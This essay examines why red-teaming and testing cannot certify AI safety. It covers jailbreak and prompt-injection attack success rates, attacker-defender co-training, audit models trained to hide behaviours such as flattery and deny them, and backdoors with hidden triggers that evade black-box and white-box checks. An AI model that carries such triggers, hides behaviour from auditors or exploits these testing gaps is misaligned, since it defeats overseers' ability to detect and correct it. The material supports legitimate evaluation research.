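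On this evidence, each round of retraining cleared a small part of a large failure region. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the experiments, KataGo's developer lists about ten ways cyclic positions differ, such as the size of the ring and whether the group inside it is safe from capture. Rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo has little data on any of them. An adversary finds one or two flaws somewhat arbitrarily and exploits them without looking for the rest.

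If each of ten features had only two values, there would be 1,024 kinds of position. A round of attack and defence took about 600 GPU-days on average, so one round for each kind would take about 614,000 GPU-days, roughly 15 times as much as all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. This assumes, too pessimistically, that a defence against one kind never helps against another. A human needs only one lesson, to capture the inner group first, but KataGo's defences carried over poorly from one variant to the next.

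The same pattern can occur in language-model agents. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. If developers retrain a detector on its attacks, AutoDojo runs the same search against the new detector, so the attacker always moves last. The two most robust defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the agent may get each piece of information that it passes to a tool, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Restricting these sources is closer to blocking a passage than to searching it again.

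### A safety theorem for attacker and defender

If developers retrain only after each attack, the defender is always trained against past attacks rather than the next one. Several groups therefore train attacker and defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, and the defender answers. A judge model then gives the exchange a score, which is used to train both roles.

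In the formal game, the attacker picks a prompt a, the defender gives a response d, and the defender's reward r(a, d) is −1 if the response is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe. The defender tries to maximize the average reward, and the attacker tries to minimize it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt.

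To prove this, suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt a₀. An attacker who always sent a₀ would push the average reward down to −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the average reward at equilibrium is −1. But a defender that refused every prompt would get at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by changing strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

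This argument treats the response to each prompt as fixed, whereas a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. Suppose a useful safe answer scores 0.1, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −1. The attacker always sends a harmful request, to which the best response is a refusal, and the defender refuses. To a second prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender would give a harmful answer one time in 11 and a useful one otherwise. The average reward there is

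(10/11) × 0.1 − 1/11 = 0,

so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it. The defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt that never comes. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet 9% of the answers to the second prompt are harmful.

Wen and colleagues exclude such cases by using a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The defender maximizes its average reward on a prompt only if every response it might give earns the highest reward possible for that prompt. A refusal earns at least 0, so each of these responses must too. The theorem defines a response as safe if its reward is at least 0, so every response the defender might give is safe.

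This second proof doesn't involve the attacker. A defender that always gives the highest-scoring response is safe because it could have refused. Training such a defender is the difficult part. An ordinary language model also gives every possible text some probability, unless its sampling method excludes unlikely words, so it can come close to this equilibrium but generally can't reach it exactly.

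### What the proofs take for granted

Both proofs assume that refusing is safe. In MAGIC's training, a response earns 1 point if the judge finds it harmless and loses 1 if not. It also earns 0.5 if it refuses or answers appropriately and loses 0.5 if not. Refusing a harmless request therefore scores 0.5, while a harmful response scores at most −0.5, so the assumption holds for these rewards. But when an agent acts in the world, refusing can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a collision-avoidance system that gives no advice can't prevent a collision.

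"Safe" in the theorems also means safe according to the judge. If the judge accepts a harmful answer, the defender can give that answer every time and still be at equilibrium. Wen and colleagues report results from two judges on 320 harmful requests. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave harmful answers to 25.0% of the requests according to Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training, and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. After MAGIC's training, the rate was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but a tester who relied on Qwen3Guard would think the trained model much safer than one who relied on GPT-4o.

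The first step of the proof by Liu and colleagues requires an attacker that can send any prompt any number of times. In practice, the attacker rewrites requests from a fixed collection and earns a reward for preserving their intent. Liu and colleagues treat such extra rewards as limits on which attackers the game allows, so the guarantee covers only the allowed attackers. They also state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one.

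Results from another co-training method, AdvGame, suggest that the choice of attackers in training affects which attacks a model learns to resist. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduces AdvGame, focuses on defending against prompts that a human can read. Training cut the success rates of two attacks that write such prompts, PAIR from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP from 48.8% to 10.0%. GCG, which adds optimized strings of characters, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%.

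### An adversary that builds environments

An attacker can also design the environments in which an agent trains. If the attacker were rewarded whenever the agent failed, it could build mazes with no way out, and the agent would learn nothing from them. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this by training a second agent in the same environments. The attacker's reward is the second agent's score minus the first agent's, so it gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail in it.

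This difference estimates the first agent's *regret*, which is how much better the best possible policy would have done. If U(π, θ) is the score of policy π in environment θ, then

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

A minimax-regret policy minimizes its largest regret over all environments. The theorem behind PAIRED applies to an equilibrium in which the adversary and the second agent jointly play a best response to the first agent. They are then effectively a single player in a zero-sum game, and the first agent's policy is minimax-regret. If the second agent is too weak, the difference in scores underestimates the regret, and the adversary is not rewarded for building an environment in which both agents fail.

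Whether a minimax-regret policy ever fails depends on which policies are possible. Suppose the delivery robot scores 1 for crossing the room and 0 otherwise. If some policy crosses in every layout that has a way through, its regret is zero in every layout. Any minimax-regret policy must then also have zero regret in every layout, so it never fails in a passable one.

Suppose two layouts look identical to the robot, but it has to go left in one and right in the other. The best it can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5 in each. A robot that also crashes half the time in a third, easy layout has the same largest regret, so it also satisfies minimax regret. Unavoidable regret in some layouts can therefore make the guarantee nearly useless for the others.

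*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a successor to PAIRED that chooses the environment and the other player together, because an agent may cope with each separately but fail with the combination. The same thesis describes MADRID, which searches for many different failures at once in an agent that has finished training, whereas KataGo's adversaries each converged on one strategy.

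The PAIRED experiments measured how often trained agents solved mazes they had not seen. A higher success rate shows that the training helped, but not that the agent's largest regret is as small as possible.

### Why a finite training run can't show that equilibrium has been reached

To show that a defender is at equilibrium, a tester has to show that no attacker could do better against it. That means searching through everything an attacker might do, which is the problem the theorem was supposed to solve. If a newly trained attacker succeeds, this proves that the defender is not at a safe equilibrium, but a failed attack proves very little.

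KataGo was trained through a form of self-play. Wang and colleagues note that idealised self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, at which no adversary could exploit the program. After more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, KataGo was superhuman but still lost 97% of its games against an adversary that amateurs can beat.

Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training against each other. They found that the attackers had increasing difficulty improving, and they describe the game as reaching an equilibrium. But attackers can also stall while the defender is still beatable. In the Go experiments, the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders, but the ninth adversary later beat those defenders. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a winning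 strategy. A tester who gave up during that time would have seen many failed attacks and missed a serious flaw in the program.

Training can also cycle. Suppose a defender can learn to block either of two attacks, but loses the ability to block one when it learns to block the other. Each time the attacker switches, the defender is retrained against the new attack. Immediately after each round of defence, the current attack always fails, though the other would succeed every time.

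For any attack that the game allows, a safe equilibrium would mean a success rate of zero. Wen and colleagues measured these rates on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack | Original model | After Self-RedTeam | After MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
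| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Both methods made the model safer against every attack, but neither brought any attack's success rate close to zero. An attack that spreads a request over several messages, and could try ten strategies for each request, still succeeded on 85.4% of requests after MAGIC's training, down from 94.9%. The defender can do much better against its training partner. In Self-RedTeam's training, the share of harmless answers levelled off near 100%.

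Training the attacker and defender together widens the search. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender kept learning, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. Most of the 35 tactics were therefore still rare or absent in the attacks the defender learned from.

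## A language model with no failures in red-team tests

After enough rounds of retraining, a model may resist every attack in a tester's toolkit. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) reported two such models in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, into jailbreaks, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as *universal* if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 with the random combinations and 385 with the expert-guided ones, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with either method.

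The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random ones were a uniform sample, the random-testing formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. Up to about 300,000 could still be. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%), and the strongest adaptive attack in 393 of 7,826 (5.02%). These rates exaggerate the gap because an adaptive attempt can use many prompts, but the fixed attacks still succeeded on at most 17 requests, compared with 393 for the adaptive attack. The two studies are consistent, because a jailbreak can work on one request without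 being universal. Still, a tester who drew 2,100 of Franco's fixed attempts at random would have a 47% chance of seeing no failures.

### Two failure rates and one clean record

Nobody can list all the prompts and tool environments a language model might meet, so a null result can only shift the odds between hypotheses. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, the fraction of prompts that get a harmful answer. Suppose the rate is p under the worse hypothesis and p/2 under the better one. If n independent prompts all get harmless answers, this multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

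Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

For 520 prompts and a p of 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

To bring Λ down to a chosen value τ, the tester needs

n = ln τ / ln((1 − p)/(1 − p/2)) ≈ 2 ln(1/τ)/p

prompts. At p = 1%, a tenfold shift (τ = 0.1) takes 458 prompts, so 520 are more than enough. But those 458 clean prompts hardly affect the odds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, which they multiply by 0.98. A tenfold shift there takes about 46,000.

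Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start even. The clean record then has to shift the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

If the tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean record can't halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 × 10^−5, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any kind of harm is that rare, since the true rates are largely unmeasured. For any harm that is, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

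Kaur also finds that at p = 1%, a clean record of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a record with a single harmful answer, though both favour the better hypothesis. The worse hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers and the better one about 2.6, so even a record with one harmful answer favours the better hypothesis by a factor of about seven. This comparison only shows which of two rates is more likely. One reproducible example is enough to prove that the model can produce a certain harmful answer, but no number of clean prompts can prove that it can't.

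### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. If a model's harm rate is 1%, seven of the eight are large enough that the model would have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers. If the rate is 0.1%, none is large enough. At that rate, a model would answer all 313 StrongREJECT prompts harmlessly 73% of the time, and all 520 AdvBench prompts harmlessly 59% of the time.

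Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on the rate for one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that fall ranges from 15% to 59%.

The audit addresses only the size of the suites. One suite, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too often, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Good results on these would be weak evidence about whether a model gives harmful answers, even if the suites were much larger.

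Test prompts also differ from what users write. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Finding no failures in the tests puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester can assume some link between the test prompts and those the model will receive.

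### Why a high success rate is not enough

A tester who adapts each prompt to the previous answer may need far fewer prompts to find a rare failure. Kaur treats each such sequence of prompts as a single trial. As before, q1 is the chance that a trial elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q0 is the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The table compares three procedures with the same success rate against dangerous models, using illustrative rates.

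| q1 | q0 | One clean campaign divides the odds of danger by | Five clean campaigns divide them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

Five clean campaigns at 90% against 85% are worth less than one at 90% against 10%. What matters is how differently the procedure performs against the two kinds of model, which Kaur calls its discrimination. (A caption in Kaur's paper puts the difference between the first two procedures at two orders of magnitude. Measured in bits, the unit Kaur uses, the paper's own figures make it about fivefold per campaign.)

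A high q0 can result from a judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. Franco had a panel of five judge models re-examine every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four agreed. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the apparent successes for one pairing of attack and model but only 15.5% for another, where a tester relying on the original judge would mostly have counted false alarms.

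In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer. In Franco's study, for example, the success rate on two attacks that all the models faced was 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. But a newer attacking model ran the tests on Fable 5.1, so the difference may partly reflect a better attacker, as Franco acknowledges.

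Kaur leaves open whether the number of trials must still grow in proportion to 1/p when the search is adaptive. Uesato and colleagues' guided search found falls thousands of times as fast as random testing did, but only when the falls resembled those of earlier versions of the agent.

### Trying the search on models with known flaws

To measure q1, a tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the failure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. A second model investigated each one and ended with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the target, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of audits. With the best of the extra tools, this rose to 58.0%.

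These rates are far below the 90% in Kaur's example. Even if false alarms never happened, one clean audit with q1 = 58% would divide the odds that the behaviour is present by only 2.4. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Since the investigator always makes ten guesses, it would also make ten about a model with no hidden behaviour, and the tester would need some way to check them.

Success rates also vary widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If a dangerous model is equally likely to have either behaviour, a single audit misses it 40% of the time on average. Five audits all miss the first behaviour about once in a million times and the second 21% of the time, for an average of 11%. If each audit had an independent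 40% chance of missing, that average would be 1%.

A positive control is also useful only to the extent that it resembles the model under test. The best tool succeeded in 87% of audits when the models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded much less often on models that had learned from example conversations. Kaur points out that q1 measured on the controls will be too high if the tested model recognises an audit and behaves well.

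### How many independent trials a red team has run

The prompts in a benchmark are often variations on a smaller number of templates, so a model that handles one well will probably handle its relatives well too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean record then shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 14 for independent prompts. Kaur describes this use of the correction as a rough approximation.

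The dependence is stronger in an adaptive campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again without using anything learned in the first.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing. Of their 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

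Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and failed in the other 24. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If these were independent, the attackers' success rate in a scenario with that many attempts and no successes would be below 1% with 95% confidence. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, so counting each attacker's work as a single trial would give at most that many trials per model. Successful attacks also didn't always work again when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model, so an attack that failed once might still succeed if repeated.

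### The chance of a new kind of failure

Successes in the competition grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was little sign that attackers were running out of ways to succeed. But many successes were alike. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a tester has to count kinds of failure rather than individual successes to know how much is left to find.

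In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The tester can check this limit after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, because checking repeatedly gives the tester more chances to be misled.

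The method works like a series of bets. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is below u, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(u − Z),

where Z is 1 if the run shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is u or more, the money doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Once it does, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u.

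If u is 1% and the tester always makes the largest bet, λ = 1, each clean run multiplies the money by 1.01. It then takes 302 clean runs, three more than with a fixed sample size. But a single new failure would cut the money to a hundredth of what it was. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bet sizes and starting times.

The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures were sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

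The sessions must be a random sample of the agent's future work, or the tester must correct for the choice of tasks with importance weights that are known and bounded. A tester who chooses from a fixed list of tasks may know these weights, but one who lets an attacking model write its own prompts usually won't. The limit also doesn't reflect how harmful a failure would be. Li and colleagues note that if an extremely unlikely failure could do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm.

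### Filling an archive without covering the space

Designers of automated attacks often encourage variety by sorting attacks into a grid. *T-MAP* (2026) combines eight kinds of harm with eight styles of attack to get 64 cells. It keeps the most successful attack found for each cell and reuses what worked there to improve attacks in others. It was tested on an agent based on GPT-5-mini in five tool environments, such as email and a web browser, with 300 generated prompts in each. On average, 57.8% of the cells contained an attack that fully achieved its harmful goal.

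A simpler method wrote one prompt for each cell without learning from the results. In three of the environments, none of its 192 prompts fully succeeded, while T-MAP succeeded in 107 of the same 192 cells. A tester using only the simpler method could have reported trying every combination of harm and style in those environments without a fully successful attack.

One prompt can't clear a cell, because each cell contains more possible prompts than anyone could list. If the delivery robot's tester divided the 10,000 layouts into 64 blocks and tried one layout in each, the grid would be full with only 0.64% of the layouts tested.

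A grid full of successful attacks isn't a complete list of failures either. T-MAP filled about 37 cells per environment on average, but its successful attacks used only about 22 different sequences of tool calls. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could fill most of the grid by presenting the same sequence in different styles.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 categories of harm and calls a category covered if more than 10% of the prompts generated for it succeed. Higher coverage therefore means the search found more failures, and a model with no failures would score zero. This is almost the opposite of coverage in the sense of how much of the space a search has ruled out. With 10,000 prompts per category, as many as 1,000 could succeed without the category counting as covered.

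Hu and colleagues also measured diversity, as the average number of topics among the successful prompts in a category, and realism, as how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. They compared an attacking model before and after several kinds of training, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target:

| Attacking model | Categories covered | Average success rate | Topics per category | Realism score |
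|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and realism | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The model trained only for success covered the most categories, but its prompts covered fewer topics and were less realistic than the untrained model's. The model trained for all three goals improved on the untrained model in every column, though each specialised model was better at its own goal.

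A prompt counts as successful only if the judge finds all five sampled answers harmful. This favours reliable attacks but can miss intermittent failures. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 80% of the time would be missed about two times in three.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the attacking model only on the nine categories it had already covered. It then covered four of the other five, although its training included no successful attacks from any of them. A tester who concluded from the first search that the target was safe in those five categories would have been wrong about at least four.

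## A model that fails only when a hidden condition holds

Jailbreaks succeed on many different prompts, so varying the prompts has a fair chance of finding one. But some failures depend on a condition that such variation will almost never meet. Suppose the delivery robot reads the label on each parcel and drives into the chair whenever the label carries one particular 20-digit number, but behaves perfectly in every other run. A tester who tries random 20-digit numbers has a 1 in 10^20 chance per run of causing the failure, while anyone who knows the number can cause it in every run by printing the number on the parcel. Security researchers call such a condition a *trigger*, and the mechanism that responds to it a *backdoor*.

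### Rare in testing, common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a tester with black-box access can misjudge a model that fails only when a hidden condition, the trigger, holds. Without the trigger, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. The trigger occurs with probability at most ε in a test and at least δ in deployment (real use after release). Each run gets a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1, and the loss gap L is the difference between the average loss with the trigger and without it.

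Such a mismatch can arise by accident. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested on data that contain hardly any snow, and its buyer lives in a snowy region.

Suppose the tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and then estimates the average loss in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, its expected error for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, is at least

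(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For ε = 1 in a million, 100,000 tests, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, this gives 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. (A simpler version of the bound, 5δL/24, gives 0.104.)

This is because the two models usually produce the same record. If the safe model has no loss, its average loss in deployment is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5. In 90.5% of campaigns, the 100,000 tests never hit the trigger, and the tester has to give the same estimate for both models. Whatever that estimate is, its errors for the two models add up to at least 0.5. Averaged over the two models, the error is therefore at least ½ × 0.905 × 0.5, or about 0.23. Srivastava's more general proof gives a bound half as large here. A tester who skipped the tests and guessed 0.25 would be off by 0.25 in both cases, so running 100,000 tests reduces the average error only from 0.25 to about 0.23 at best.

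### Letting the tester choose the inputs

An adaptive tester can pick each input in the light of earlier answers. To make this useless, Srivastava scatters the trigger over the inputs at random. A hash function, which turns each input into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, decides which inputs set off the failure: those whose number is below ε. The answers for inputs already tried give no information about the next one, so every new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester chose it. The chance that m tests include a trigger is at most mε, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

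(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this is 2.25 × 10^−7, or about 2 in 10 million. The passive bound is 500,000 times larger.

Most of that difference doesn't come from how the tester chooses inputs. The adaptive bound doesn't contain δ. A trigger scattered at random is, on average, just as rare in deployment as in testing, so the unsafe model's average loss in deployment is about one in a million. A tester who reported zero loss without running any tests would be wrong by only that much. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't produce a trigger that is rare in testing but common in deployment. To get such a trigger, either whoever supplies the deployment inputs must have privileged information, such as the number on the robot's labels, or the proof must include an assumption about what the tester can compute.

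The passive bound avoids the issue by assuming a large δ from the start. It applies to testers who can only sample from the wrong distribution. But if snow is the trigger, a tester who can choose the conditions can drive the car in snow.

### Triggers protected by cryptography

In Srivastava's third result, deployment inputs can depend on a secret that the tester lacks. The secret reverses a trapdoor function f, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse otherwise. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves if f(π) = x. If each part is a string of n bits, a random test meets this condition with probability 2^-n. Someone with the secret can calculate a matching π for any x, so every input in deployment can be a trigger and δ = 1. Srivastava concludes that no efficient tester without the secret can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than by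 guessing.

This holds only if the tester can't calculate f. Otherwise, as Srivastava points out, the tester could pick any π, calculate x = f(π) and submit the pair. Even then, the proof requires more than f being hard to reverse. RSA, a standard trapdoor function, raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number. It always turns 1 into 1, so a tester who entered 1 for both π and x would trigger the failure without knowing the key.

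Digital signatures don't have this weakness, because a secure scheme stops anyone without the secret key from producing even one valid signature. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses them to build backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval program. The firm adds a signature check that treats part of each application as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the program's decision. The firm can then sell applicants a service that guarantees approval by changing a few insignificant digits of their application.

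If one-way functions exist, which nearly all cryptography assumes, no efficient search can find an application that the altered program treats differently from the original. This holds even if the searcher can read the whole program, though they might notice that it contains a signature check. Seeing other customers' altered applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one. The firm can also build the network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged.

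Goldwasser and colleagues also built a second kind of backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who can read the network's weights. It works for networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and rigs only the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the rigged network from a normal one, even given all its weights and training data. But a small change to any input can flip the rigged network's answer.

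An efficient checker that examines finished networks and accepts those without a backdoor would therefore also accept those with one, so it couldn't certify that small changes to an input are harmless. However, anyone who has both an altered input and the original can subtract one from the other and recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training, which would adjust the random weights.

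Some defences work without finding the backdoor. The client can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the firm used them. The client can also add random noise to each input and average the network's answers, which neutralizes the backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan larger changes.

### Safety as a claim about every input

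Testing has a logical limit even when nobody is hiding anything. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares two claims about a program. "The program is unsafe" means that some input x makes it break the rule within some number of steps s, so one example proves it. "The program is safe" means that no x and s produce a violation, so passed tests prove it only if they cover every case. Logicians call the first kind of claim Σ₁ and the second Π₁.

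Kang and Kim derive a stronger result from Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a tester uses any computable method to propose inputs and any computable rule for when to give up, it will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, provided the safety requirement being tested meets mild conditions. A better AI model for proposing inputs finds more violations within a given budget but can't remove this limit.

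The limit disappears if there are finitely many cases and the tester can list them all, knows the list is complete, and can check each one. The deterministic, resettable delivery robot with 10,000 layouts is an example. A real computer also has finitely many states, but far too many to check, so Kang and Kim treat its safety as a claim that testing can't settle in practice.

A proof can cover all the cases without checking them one by one. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, that no step of the program can make false, and that rules out a violation. Suppose the robot crosses a room where nothing else moves, and its distance from the nearest furniture starts out greater than its braking distance. If its program allows a movement only when the distance will still be greater afterwards, and otherwise brakes, the robot can never hit anything. An analyst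 can check this one step at a time, and it holds for any number on the parcel, as long as the rule controls every movement. Turing's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, so it doesn't forbid such proofs.

Even a correct proof depends on assumptions it doesn't prove. Kang and Kim list four: the program that checks the proof must work properly, the underlying theory must be consistent, the formal rule must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system. The first has already failed in practice. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several errors in it that AI systems had helped to find. One of these errors had let an AI agent "prove" a false statement.

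### What a look inside the model can add

With white-box access, a tester can look for the trigger's effect inside the model. Srivastava considers a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and reports whether the trigger is active. Let α₁ be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. According to Srivastava, the tester can estimate the average loss in deployment to within r, with probability at least 1 − η, from

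18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²)

samples from deployment and as many from testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, r = 0.05 and η = 5%, that is about 62,000 of each. The number doesn't depend on ε, so the rarity of the trigger in testing seems not to matter.

The promise is weaker than it looks, because a tester who can score samples from deployment can get the same accuracy without a probe by averaging the losses of 738 of them. The proof also contains an error in the step that corrects for the probe's mistakes, where it replaces the product of the trigger's frequency and the loss the trigger causes with the loss alone. If the scored samples contain almost no triggers, almost everything a 90% accurate probe flags is a false alarm, and the formula returns the loss on ordinary inputs.

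A probe would be more useful to a tester who has a record of real inputs but can't score the outcomes. About 1,150 of those inputs would be enough to estimate the trigger's frequency to within 0.05. But the tester has to know α₁, and measuring it requires examples of the trigger.

Many attackers plant a backdoor by adding examples to a model's training data that pair triggers with bad behaviour, and the model has to learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check. Cryptographic backdoors have to be planted another way, such as by changing the weights directly.

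Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the poisoned models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, the poisoned models and the reconstructions were both about 50% accurate, no better than chance.

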